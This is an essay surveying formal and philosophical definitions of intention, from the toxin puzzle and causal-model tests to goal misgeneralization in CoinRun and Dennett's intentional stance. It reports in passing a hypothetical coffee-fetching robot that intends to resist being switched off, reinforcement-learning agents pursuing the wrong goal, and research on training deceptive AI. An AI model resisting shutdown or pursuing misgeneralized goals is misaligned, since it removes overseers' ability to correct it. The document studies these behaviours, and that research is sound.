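By the afternoon, nothing she does can affect the payment, so she will be better off by 1 if she doesn't drink the toxin. She can work this out tonight, so she expects not to drink it. That means she doesn't intend to drink it, and she won't get the money. She can't plan to intend it at midnight and change her mind afterwards, because someone who plans to change her mind doesn't have the intention. The contract also rules out tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a hitman who will kill her if she doesn't drink.

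Kavka concludes that intentions are dispositions to act that depend on reasons for acting. The woman would get a million dollars for intending to drink, but she has no reason to drink. He compares intention with belief, which depends on evidence. Few people could make themselves believe the moon is made of cheese, even for a million dollars.

Cohen and Levesque's definition leads to the same conclusion, since it implies that she intends to drink only if she believes she will. But it doesn't explain why she can't acquire that belief. She can't because she sees no reason to drink, and the definition doesn't include reasons for acting.

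The philosopher David Gauthier proposed a way to win the money. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, quotes his rule that it can be rational to commit to an act and carry it out, even when doing something else would then be better. One must expect to do better than if one had made no commitment. Drinking after committing is worth 99, and never committing is worth 0, so it is rational for the woman to drink. If she accepts this rule, she can expect to drink tomorrow, so she can intend it tonight.

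Accepting Gauthier's rule would plausibly make her richer, but it is less plausible that this makes drinking rational. At three in the afternoon she already has the money, and drinking will only cause her a day of pain. A billionaire could also reward people for believing that the moon is made of cheese, but the reward would not be evidence about the moon.

In later work, Bratman looked for a rule that would explain why people should stick to some plans but not to the plan to drink the toxin. He suggested asking how the agent will feel, at the end of the plan, about having stuck to it. If a woman resolves to have only one glass of wine with dinner and is tempted by a second, she will probably be glad tomorrow that she kept her resolution. But if she drinks the toxin, she will wish she hadn't. On this view, a rational planner keeps the wine resolution but doesn't drink the toxin, so she can't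 intend to drink it and doesn't get the million.

Kavka allows an exception for someone who takes pride in never breaking a promise to herself. She could promise herself to drink the toxin and win the million, because breaking the promise would hurt her pride that afternoon, which gives her a reason to drink. The woman who promised to help her brother move also has a reason to act, because she will still owe him her help on Saturday. Unlike the million, which cannot support an intention to drink the toxin, that obligation can support her intention to help.

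In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) tried to solve the puzzle by calculating expected values. He assumes that the detector can make mistakes and compares four options, one of which is to intend to drink and say so truthfully. If the detector is right 80 percent of the time, a sincere intention gives an 80 percent chance of the million and a pretended one gives a 20 percent chance. But Wapner finds that the action the model recommends is irrational, which makes the model useless to a rational player. He thinks we can learn something about intention from this failure. One likely cause is that the calculation treats "intend to drink" as an option the player can simply choose, which Kavka denies.

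### Which systems have intentions

A notion is primitive in a theory if the theory uses it without defining it. Cohen and Levesque define intention but treat belief and preference as primitive. Rao and Georgeff treat all three as primitive. *Intention is commitment with expectation* notes that logics of this kind usually take belief and goals as primitive and differ in how they treat intention.

None of these logics determines which physical systems have the attitudes. A model for the driver contains three sets of worlds, and we can write down three such sets for a thermostat. In its belief world the room is cold and could either warm up or stay cold, and in its goal and intention worlds the room warms up. These sets can satisfy all the axioms, but that is no evidence that the thermostat intends anything.

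Logicians also disagree about which axioms to use. In *BDI logics for BDI architectures*, Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2017) found no "consensual logical account of intentions". They also complained that the logics and the working software based on belief, desire and intention had developed with little influence on each other.

The computer scientist Yoav Shoham proposed a more modest aim in *Logical Theories of Intention and the Database Perspective* (2009). Van Zee, Dastani and colleagues explain that he distinguished psychological, social and artifactual perspectives on intention, each with its own standard for judging a theory. A theory for an artifact such as a planning program doesn't have to fit human psychology. In a 2010 talk, Shoham called his approach an "unabashed computational perspective".

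On the database view, a program stores its beliefs in one database and the actions it plans to take, with their times, in another. If it adds a plan to take Highway 280 at noon, it can also assume that it will be on 280 at noon, and it must not add an action that requires it to be on Highway 101 then. If it later deletes the plan, it must also delete the beliefs that depended on it. Van Zee and colleagues showed that an earlier logic for such databases had incomplete axioms and too weak a test for whether beliefs and intentions fit together, and fixed both.

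This is useful for building a program that makes plans, but it can't show whose intentions the program stores. An online calendar that blocks double bookings keeps its entries consistent, and its owner may arrange her whole week around them. But an entry such as "dentist, Tuesday at ten" records the owner's intention to go to the dentist, not an intention of the calendar's.

More recently, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proposed measuring commitment from a system's behavior, using a number called an intention quotient. An agent shows commitment to a goal if its quotient for that goal stays high from some point on, and drops sharply only when the agent believes it has achieved the goal or no longer can. The measure uses the highest and lowest probabilities of reaching the goal in place of the agent's beliefs about its chances, so one can test a delivery robot for commitment without first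 listing its beliefs and desires. But someone still has to choose which goal to test for, and the probabilities may describe the robot's chances accurately even if it has no beliefs about them.

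## Intention as the reason for an action

In logics of belief, desire and intention, the modeller has to decide which consequences of a visit to the dentist are means and which are side effects. Another approach is to ask what the patient would do if one of the consequences were going to happen anyway. He would stay at home if the tooth were going to heal without a dentist, but he would still go if he were going to feel the same pain at home. So his reason for going is the repaired tooth, not the pain.

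Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this idea into a definition. An agent acts with the intention of causing an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In one of their examples, Alice waters her plants and they grow. She wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she waters them intending to make them grow. The definition covers the purpose of an action, not plans to act later.

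### A causal model that includes a decision

To work out what would happen if an outcome were guaranteed, we need a model of what causes what. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in separating questions about prediction from questions about intervention, which is a change made from outside the system. A falling barometer lets us predict rain, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. A third kind of question, the counterfactual, is about what would have happened if something had been different. To answer it, we need an equation for each variable that gives its value from its causes. These equations, together with probabilities for the background factors the model doesn't explain, make up a structural causal model.

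A structural causal influence model also includes an agent. The model has a decision variable, whose value depends on the policy the agent chooses, and one or more utility variables. To guarantee an outcome, we replace its equation with a fixed value and leave the other equations unchanged.

In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance. The fire also destroys the car of his neighbour Alice, as he knew it would. Suppose that the insurance is worth 10 to him and that setting the fire costs him 2 in effort and risk. Let D be 1 if he sets the fire and 0 if he doesn't. Let I be 1 if the insurer pays, and let C be 1 if the car burns. Bob's utility is U:

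I = D

C = D

U = 10I − 2D

Setting the fire gives him 10 − 2 = 8, and not setting it gives him 0. If we replace the first equation with I = 1, so that the insurer pays no matter what he does, not setting the fire gives him 10. That is better than 8, so he intended to get the money. If we instead replace the second equation with C = 1, so that the car burns no matter what he does, not setting the fire still gives him 0, so he didn't intend to destroy the car.

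The test also applies to means. If lightning were certain to burn down the garage, Bob would get his 10 without doing anything, so he intended to destroy the garage, even though he wanted it destroyed only for the money. Ward and colleagues describe a robot that fetches coffee. It similarly intends to get the beans, run the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off, because it could skip any of these steps whose result was already guaranteed.

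The law is sometimes stricter about side effects. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which requires that the person wanted the result, from indirect intent, which also covers results that were almost certain to follow. A man who blows up a plane to collect insurance on it has indirect intent to kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intent.

### Several variables at once

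Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) had already defined intention with causal models in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*. Their agent assigns probabilities to the causal models that might be true and utilities to the possible outcomes. The agent intends to affect a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good once that variable is fixed at the value the chosen action would give it.

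Testing one variable at a time isn't enough, however. Suppose Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were going to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The simple test therefore implies that he intended neither death. To fix this, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner allow the test to hold several variables fixed together. If both deaths were certain anyway, Louis would have nothing to gain from the bomb, so he intended both.

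The definition also requires the set of variables to be minimal, meaning that no smaller set taken from it passes the test. Without this condition, Bob would count as intending to destroy the car. If the money and the burnt car were both certain, not setting the fire would give him 10, so the two together pass. But the money alone also passes, so the car is not in the minimal set.

The result also depends on which alternatives we consider. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist, Daniel, who can pay for 5 schools and 4 clinics or for 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and running either programme costs 1. He chooses the first programme, which is worth 8. If the 5 schools were certain, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so the schools alone pass the test and Daniel seems not to have intended the clinics. If we compare his choice only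 with doing nothing, the result changes. Doing nothing would be worth 5 if the schools were certain and 4 if the clinics were, both less than 8, but it would be worth 9 if both were certain. Only the schools and clinics together now pass the test, so Daniel intended both, which is surely right.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action with a set of alternatives, called the reference set, which the modeller chooses. They suggest that it include doing nothing, what people expect the agent to do, or what society considers the moral choice. These suggestions are sensible, but two people who agree about everything Daniel wants and believes can still choose different reference sets and so disagree about what he intended.

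### Two faults in the definition

A surgeon who removes part of a cancerous lung intends to affect whether the patient lives, but that leaves open whether she intends the patient to live or die. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends to bring about the best of the outcomes it thinks possible. The surgeon therefore intends a cure, even if the patient dies. They admit that this works less well when success is unlikely. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes to win the jackpot, but it would be strange to say he intends to.

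Ward and colleagues use the example of an app that recommends videos to show two faults in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention. The app scores whenever its user watches, and she watches anything that suits her taste or is addictive. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which gives it the highest score. Under the definition, the app intends her to leave videos running in her sleep because that is the best possible outcome, even though its recommendations can't influence whether she falls asleep. The definition also implies that the app doesn't intend her to watch while she is awake, because that outcome is only second best, even though getting her to do so is the reason it chose those videos.

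To correct both faults, Ward and colleagues drop the condition about the best outcome and fix variables only in some settings. A setting is one way the background factors might turn out. For example, a spy sends signals that lead enemy submarines into minefields. He intends the submarines to go east in settings where the mines are to the east, and west in settings where the mines are to the west.

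Let π be the policy the agent follows and π′ an alternative from the reference set. The agent intentionally causes an outcome in a setting if we can choose a set of variables that includes the outcome's variable, and settings for each of them, including the present one for the outcome itself, such that

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when the chosen variables have, in the chosen settings, the values π would give them

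No smaller choice of variables or settings may satisfy the inequality.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that lightning will burn down Bob's garage tonight. Setting the fire is still worth 8, and not setting it is now worth 0.2 × 10 = 2. If we guarantee the money only in the settings without lightning, not setting the fire is worth 10, so those settings are enough to make it the better choice. Minimality removes the settings with lightning, because Bob would be paid in them anyway. Bob therefore intentionally causes the payment only if there is no lightning. For the same reason, the app doesn't intentionally cause the user to leave videos running in her sleep.

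### Causes and paths

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the model that represents the agent's beliefs. "Actual cause" is a technical term from Halpern's work on causation. Suppose Suzy shatters a bottle with a rock while Billy waits, ready to throw if she doesn't. The bottle would have shattered without her throw, but her throw is still an actual cause, because the bottle would have stayed whole if she hadn't thrown and Billy had still not thrown.

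The definition handles backups like Billy less well than this theorem might suggest. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a case from Harry Frankfurt in which Jones poisons Smith. Another man, Black, is waiting nearby and would have persuaded Jones to shoot Smith if Jones hadn't used the poison. Suppose Jones thinks there is a small chance that someone like Black is there. In the settings where Black is there, Smith dies whatever Jones decides, so minimality removes them, just as it removed the settings with lightning. By Ward and colleagues' definition, Jones then does not intentionally cause Smith's death if Black is there. But Jones used the poison to kill Smith, and Smith died from it. A defender could rightly say that Jones still has an intention to kill, because he intentionally causes the death in every setting without Black, but a court would want to know whether he intentionally caused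 this death.

Two further theorems concern a model's diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. In Bob's diagram no arrow leads from the car to his utility, so we can rule out an intention to destroy the car from the diagram alone, without any numbers. Conversely, if a diagram has such a path, the agent intends the outcome under some equations and probabilities, but not necessarily under all of them.

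Suppose that Bob hates Alice, so there is an arrow from the car to his utility. The money is worth 10 to him, and setting the fire itself lowers his utility by 2. If the loss of her car is worth 1 to him, setting the fire gives him 9 in total. Not setting it gives him 10 if the money is guaranteed, so that guarantee is still enough to stop him, and he welcomes the loss of the car without intending it. If the loss of her car is worth 3, setting the fire gives him 11. Not setting it gives him 10 if only the money is guaranteed, 3 if only the loss of the car is guaranteed, and 13 if both are. Only guaranteeing both is enough to stop him, so he now intends to destroy the car as well as to get the money. This change happens when the loss of the car is worth more than 2 to him, because he would then set the fire for that reason alone.

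### Joint reasons and mistaken identity

People often act for several reasons, none of which would be enough alone. Ward and colleagues describe a woman who gives to charity because she wants to help people, wants her friends to think well of her and likes the tax deduction. She would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 and the donation costs 5, so giving is worth 12 − 5 = 7. If one benefit were certain whether or not she gave, keeping the money would be worth only 4, and she would still give. If any two were certain, keeping it would be worth 8, and she would not. Each pair is therefore a minimal set, and she intends all three benefits because each belongs to a pair. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but she does not intend to, because it is worth nothing to her and so belongs to no minimal set.

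The definition also has trouble when one thing an agent wants leads to another. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, a student studies for an exam. Studying lowers her utility by 1, good grades are worth 10, and they will get her a job that is also worth 10, so studying is worth 19. If good grades were certain, the job would follow, and not studying would be worth 20, so good grades pass the test alone. If the job were certain but her grades were poor, not studying would be worth only 10, so the job fails the test alone. By this definition, she intends to get good grades but not the job, which is plainly wrong. Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result, because it also requires minimal sets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner respond by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring. The accomplishment and the job then form a minimal set, so she counts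 as intending the job, even though nothing about her has changed.

Whether an agent intended an outcome also depends on what the agent believed. In an example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In a model of the facts, the pedestrian's death gives Louis what he wants, because the pedestrian is his uncle. But Louis believes they are different people, so in a model of his beliefs the pedestrian's death doesn't help him. Ward and colleagues use the model of his beliefs, so Louis didn't intend to kill the pedestrian, or to kill his uncle by running him over. This is the right answer, but to get it we must already know what Louis believed.

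### Can a bomber intend the explosion and not the deaths?

The distinction between means and side effects matters in the ethics of war. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains the principle that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. The usual example compares two bomber pilots. One attacks a military target, knowing that civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to frighten the enemy into surrender.

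The counterfactual test distinguishes the two pilots. If the civilians were going to die anyway and their deaths would bring about the surrender, the second pilot could stay at home, but the first would still have to destroy the military target.

But it is hard to say exactly what the second pilot needs. Delaney (2015), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect*, reports a case that Mark Johnston and David Lewis devised independently. The enemy's commanders sit in a war room and see only screens that alert them when a huge bomb explodes over one of their cities. They surrender because of the explosion, not the deaths. If the deaths were certain but there was no explosion, they would not surrender, so by the test the pilot intends only the explosion. *Byproducts, Side-Effects, and the Law of War* (2023) describes a similar argument about a "sophisticated" terror bomber, who needs the civilians only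 to appear dead. Yet these pilots seem morally no better than an ordinary terror bomber. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, because the deaths seem too close to the intended effect to be a mere side effect.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show how the problem arises in a causal model. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and an agent can divert it onto a loop of track where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, and the hit stops the trolley, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the only variable is his death, and the death stops the trolley, the agent intends to kill him. They suggest using the second model if the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. But by that rule, a pilot could avoid intending any deaths by imagining that the civilians miraculously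 escape.

Delaney once proposed counting the deaths as intended when the pilot chooses them and the bombing as a package. He now thinks this counts too many deaths as intended, because a pilot who attacks a military target also chooses a package that includes civilian deaths. The philosopher Warren Quinn proposed asking whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves his purpose. Quinn's test covers the man on the loop and the civilians who must appear dead. It is less clear that it covers the war-room case, because the same explosion over an empty city would also make the commanders surrender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged.

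People's judgements about intention may also depend on whether they approve of the act. The philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people are more likely to say someone caused a result intentionally if they disapprove of the result. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, an agent diverts a trolley onto a workman to save a rare wildflower. Some people might say that this agent intended the workman's death, but that someone who diverted the trolley to save five people did not. The counterfactual test gives the same answer in both cases, since the workman's death saves neither the flower nor the five people. If people ordinarily use "intend" partly to condemn, no definition based only on the agent's beliefs and utilities will match their usage exactly.

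### Inferring intention from behaviour

We usually don't know an AI system's utilities or its model of the world. Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition, of behavioural intention, which requires neither. We fix an outcome in the system's real environment and see whether its policy changes. Let Γ be a rule that says which policy the system would adopt in each version of its environment. The system behaviourally intends an outcome if there is a minimal choice of variables and settings, including that outcome, for which

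Γ(environment) ≠ Γ(environment with those variables fixed)

This matches the earlier definition under two conditions. First, the system must always adopt a policy with the highest expected utility, however we change its environment. Then, if it switches policies once the money is certain, the new policy must be at least as good as the old one, which is what the earlier definition requires. Second, the system must follow its original policy instead of the alternative only if this gives it strictly more utility. A man who waters his garden every evening out of habit, even in the rain, violates this second condition. The test would find no change in his behaviour, although he may have started watering to keep his plants alive.

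Ward and colleagues concede that a very wide range of systems may have intentions under the behavioural definition, because many things adapt when their environment changes. For example, if a log fire keeps a room warm, a thermostat leaves the heating off. Its policy is still to heat below 20 degrees and otherwise stop, so strictly speaking it hasn't shown any intention. But we can't observe a whole policy from outside, so in practice testers look for changes in what a system does, and by that standard the thermostat intends the room to be warm.

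### The coin and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained programs to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the programs still avoided obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

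A program that ignores coins will still run into some of them by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that the trained program got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, compared with 55.50 percent for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Ward and colleagues apply their behavioural test to these results. The program keeps running to the end of the level when the coin is directly in front of it, so they conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. They note that a complete test would have to check every minimal set that includes getting the coin, which isn't feasible. They argue that the result still shows that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the program's policy.

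More varied training changes the result. Langosco and colleagues found that programs became much better at getting the coin when just 2 percent of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), researchers trained a program with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level, and it learned to collect coins anywhere in the level. If the coin is directly in front of it, such a program takes the coin instead of running to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that this program intended to get the coin.

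These experiments only approximate the test, because putting a coin within reach makes it easy to get but doesn't guarantee that the program will get it. Langosco and colleagues also point out that a program trained to seek a coin in one place might not recognize it elsewhere. In that case, running past the coin wouldn't show that the program was indifferent to coins, just as Louis's horror at hitting a pedestrian doesn't show that he wanted his uncle to live.

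It is also hard to say what the first programs did intend. They might have been trying to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level, where the coin had always been. Langosco and colleagues found in further experiments that moving right was the better explanation.

In another of their games, the program needed keys to open chests, and only opening chests gave a reward. There were twice as many chests as keys during training and twice as many keys as chests in the test. In the test, the program routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. It had learned to seek keys, which were only a means to the reward, even when the extra ones were useless.

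### Early tests on a language model

Ward and colleagues also tried the behavioural test on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, in early demonstrations that used a few short conversations. In one, a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended aspirin for anyone without an allergy. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to seek medical help. But a table with one stock answer for people who have an ambulance coming and another for people who don't would also pass this test.

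In another conversation, the researchers told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. When they told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it tried to get the user to say "monkey" first. This is better evidence, because GPT-4 adjusted to whether the goal had already been achieved and to what achieving it required. However, the researchers had assigned it that goal.

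The definition gave the wrong result in one example. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Because GPT-4's behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was guaranteed, the definition implied that it had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, as Louis did not connect the pedestrian with his uncle. Or it may have known all along that the instructions were for C-4, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm than to being helpful. In the second case, they say, it may have intended to teach the user after all. A further test could have the user say that they did not know how to make C-4. If GPT-4 refused again, the likely cause would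 be the mention of C-4 and not the guarantee.

### Belief and design

Researchers still disagree about how to define intention for AI systems. *Towards Responsible AI* notes that Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, in a well-known textbook, call the attempt to define it formally "the road to hell".

One difficulty is whether programs have beliefs. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition, in which someone acts with the intention of bringing about a result if they want it, believe that the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A program trained with rewards for a result might count as wanting it. But model-free programs, including the ones that ran past the coin, learn which actions to favour without learning a model of what those actions cause, so it may be a stretch to say that they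 have beliefs about the results.

Ward and colleagues could answer that, as Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved, a system that chooses almost optimally across enough changes to its environment must encode an approximate causal model of that environment. This result gives some support for ascribing beliefs to the programs that found the coin wherever it was, but much less for the programs that ran past it, because they did badly as soon as the coin moved.

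*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses Ward and colleagues' definition to separate deception from accidental misleading, and looks for intention in a system's design. An outcome counts as intentional if the algorithm has its structure in order to cause that outcome. This avoids asking what the system believes, but the purpose of the structure is normally the designer's. The researchers who trained the first coin programs designed the reward to make them collect coins, so by this standard the programs intended to get the coins even when they ran past them.

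## Whether a goal is in the system or in the observer's description

Someone playing chess against a computer could in principle predict its next move by following every electric current through its chips, or by working through its program line by line. It is much quicker to assume that the computer wants to win and knows the rules, and then look for its best move. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called these three methods the physical stance, the design stance and the intentional stance. Taking the intentional stance towards something means treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will act rationally on them.

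Many people accept that the intentional stance is a useful trick for dealing with computers. Dennett went further and argued that to have beliefs and goals is just to behave in ways the stance predicts reliably and in detail. On his view, a chess computer wants to win in the same sense as a human opponent does, although the human wants many other things too.

### A robot for the twenty-fifth century

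Searle would object that the computer's wish to win is only a way of talking, because its purpose comes from the people who built it. Dennett (1988) answers with a thought experiment in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you arrange to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401 and build a robot to carry the capsule and keep it safe. The robot will have no one to guide it for four hundred years, so it has to find energy, learn from its errors, make its own plans and bargain with other robots, one of which might even talk it into a project that gets you killed.

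On Searle's view, all the robot's goals are still derived, since you built it to protect you. Dennett replies that by the same reasoning our own goals are derived, because we exist to serve the interests of our genes, which cannot think at all. The biologist Richard Dawkins described animals in this way, as survival machines for their genes.

Searle could answer that natural selection has no purposes, so there is nothing for our goals to derive from. Dennett agrees that selection has no foresight, but he concludes that if two accounts of what a thought means fit all the evidence equally well, no further fact decides between them. We can ask a vending machine's owner which coins it should accept, but we can't ask natural selection what a thought should mean. Other philosophers think an organism's evolutionary history settles such questions.

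Dennett illustrates the point with a tribe that uses the word "glug" for an invisible, explosive gas in its marshes. The only such gas they have encountered is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, a different explosive gas, they call it glug too. They have made a mistake if "glug" means methane, but not if it means any gas of this general sort. They know no chemistry, so nothing they have said or thought distinguishes the two meanings. Dennett thinks there is no hidden right answer about which meaning is correct, because "there is nothing to tell".

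This argument is persuasive about glug, because the example leaves out anything that could make a difference, but it is less persuasive about most human goals. When the woman promised to help her brother move house, she meant her brother and not any man who looks like him, and she would be annoyed to find she had carried a stranger's boxes. Dennett can accept this, since her annoyance is part of the behaviour that someone taking the intentional stance has to predict. He denies only that something beyond all such facts makes her goal original.

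### A goal for every system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, turn the idea into mathematics. They start with a system's policy, π, which gives the probability of each action after each possible sequence of inputs and actions. An observer then imagines an environment, ε, that responds to the system's actions with new inputs. Sometimes it also produces a success signal, which the system can't see. The observer may treat the system as if it had the beliefs and the goal in ε when, for every other policy π′,

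P(at least one success, given π and ε) ≥ P(at least one success, given π′ and ε)

The imagined environment contains a belief about how the world responds and a goal, meaning what counts as success. This environment need not resemble the system's real surroundings, because people can act sensibly on false beliefs.

For example, an observer might say that a thermostat believes it controls the heating in an ordinary house, and that it succeeds if an inspector who comes once, at a random time, finds the room at 20 degrees. The thermostat's policy is good for that environment. But it is also optimal for an environment where success is guaranteed, as is any other policy, even a rock's. Every system can therefore be described as an agent in at least one trivial way.

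Requiring the system's policy to be the only optimal one would not exclude every trivial reading. McGregor and colleagues prove that the policies that meet this requirement for some environment are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond to the same history with the same action. A policy that involves chance is a mixture of deterministic policies. If the mixture is optimal, so is each policy in it, and the mixture is therefore not the only optimal policy. Conversely, for any deterministic policy, we can imagine an environment where the first departure from it makes success impossible. We could therefore still describe a thermostat as pursuing a goal by attributing to it the belief that it is in such an environment.

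*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) uses a problem from game theory to show that the first half of the proof can fail for systems with limited memory. In a simple version, a driver has to take the second exit from a motorway, but the exits look alike and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. If he tosses a coin at each exit, he has a one in four chance of taking the second, and no other policy open to him does as well. Tossing a coin at each exit is not a mixture of always turning off and never turning off, so a policy that involves chance can be the only optimal one.

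Another of their results concerns how the attributed beliefs change over time. Suppose a castaway wants at least one message in a bottle to reach a ship, and he will never find out whether any did. The current around his island always runs the same way, with a 90 percent chance that it runs east. A bottle reaches a ship only if he throws it in on the side the current runs towards. On Monday he throws one in from the east beach. On Tuesday he should throw his last bottle in from the west beach, because if the current runs east, the first bottle has already arrived and the second makes no difference.

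On Tuesday he therefore acts like a man who is certain that the current runs west. McGregor and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a policy is optimal for an imagined environment, the rest of the policy will later be optimal for an updated version of that environment. The observer updates the environment by applying Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, to what the system has observed and done, while assuming that no success has yet occurred. For the castaway, this raises the probability of a westward current from 0.1 to 1. The observer could instead say that the castaway still thinks the current probably runs east but doesn't care about a second success. Both descriptions fit everything he does, although they give him different beliefs and values.

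McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to judge which interpretations of a system are better. A thermostat can be interpreted as trying to keep a room warm or as trying to avoid a single wrong click, and the framework doesn't rank either interpretation above the other.

### Looking inside the system

Two systems can have the same policy but work very differently inside, so Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a test based on internal states. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a reinforcement learning problem in which the agent can't see the full state of the world and has to infer it. A system passes the test only if each of its internal states can be interpreted as a belief about this hidden state. Under this interpretation, whenever the system receives an input and changes state, its new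 belief must be the one that Bayes' rule gives. Its output must also always be the best action given its current belief and the problem's rewards.

In their example, the internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden switch is in position 1. Suppose the number is 0.5. The machine takes action 2, receives input 1, and changes its number to

9/5 − 72/(5 × 0.5 + 60) = 0.648

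In the problem that they use to interpret the machine, this action leaves the switch in position 1 with a probability of 0.45. Input 1 then comes with a probability of 0.9 if the switch is in position 1, and 0.4 if it is in position 2. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of position 1 is

(0.45 × 0.9)/(0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

The machine's arithmetic therefore matches Bayes' rule, although the machine contains no switch and never receives a reward. Biehl and Virgo require only that the beliefs be consistent with one another, so the beliefs can be incorrect.

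This test is stricter because the interpretation must fit how the system works as well as what it does, but a thermostat still passes. We can say it believes the room is cold when its metal strip bends one way and warm when the strip bends the other way. Any deterministic machine passes if we imagine a hidden state that always matches the machine's own state and a reward for doing whatever the machine does in that state. Looking inside the system rules out some interpretations, but the observer still has to choose one.

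### Three readings of a thermostat

Observers often try to work out what someone wants by assuming that she is good at getting it. People make mistakes, however, so the observer also has to work out how she turns her wishes into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this second part a planner. A planner, p, takes a reward function, R, and produces a policy:

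p(R) = π

The observer can see only π. For a thermostat, R might be 1 for heating a cold room or staying off in a warm room, and 0 for anything else. At least three pairs then fit its behaviour.

A rational planner with reward R chooses the action with the highest reward, so it heats when the room is cold and stops when it is warm.

An anti-rational planner with reward −R chooses the action with the lowest reward. In a cold room, heating is worth −1 and staying off is worth 0, so it heats. Under this description, a comfortable room has negative value for the thermostat, which always takes the worst action by its own standards.

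An indifferent planner heats below 20 degrees and stops otherwise, whatever the reward is. Here the reward is 0 for everything, and the thermostat follows its rule without having a goal.

More observation can't separate these pairs, because they predict the same behavior at every temperature. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner would produce that policy from that reward function. This is a serious problem for a machine that is supposed to help someone by working out what she wants. If it can't rule out any reward function, then for anything it does, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

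Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this sort of problem, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the pair. If a pair fits a person's behaviour, we can work out her policy by applying the planner to the reward, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. But once we have the policy, a few more lines of code give us the indifferent planner with zero reward, so this absurd pair is about as simple as any pair that fits. And adding two minus signs to the true pair gives us its anti-rational twin, so those two pairs are about equally simple.

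Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, as a conjecture rather than a theorem, that the sensible pair is probably more complicated than the absurd ones. In one experiment, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security numbers were willing to pay more for goods if the digits were high. A sensible account of what these people want has to treat this effect as a bias and include how strong it is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. The whole argument depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since any given pair has a very short description in a strange enough language.

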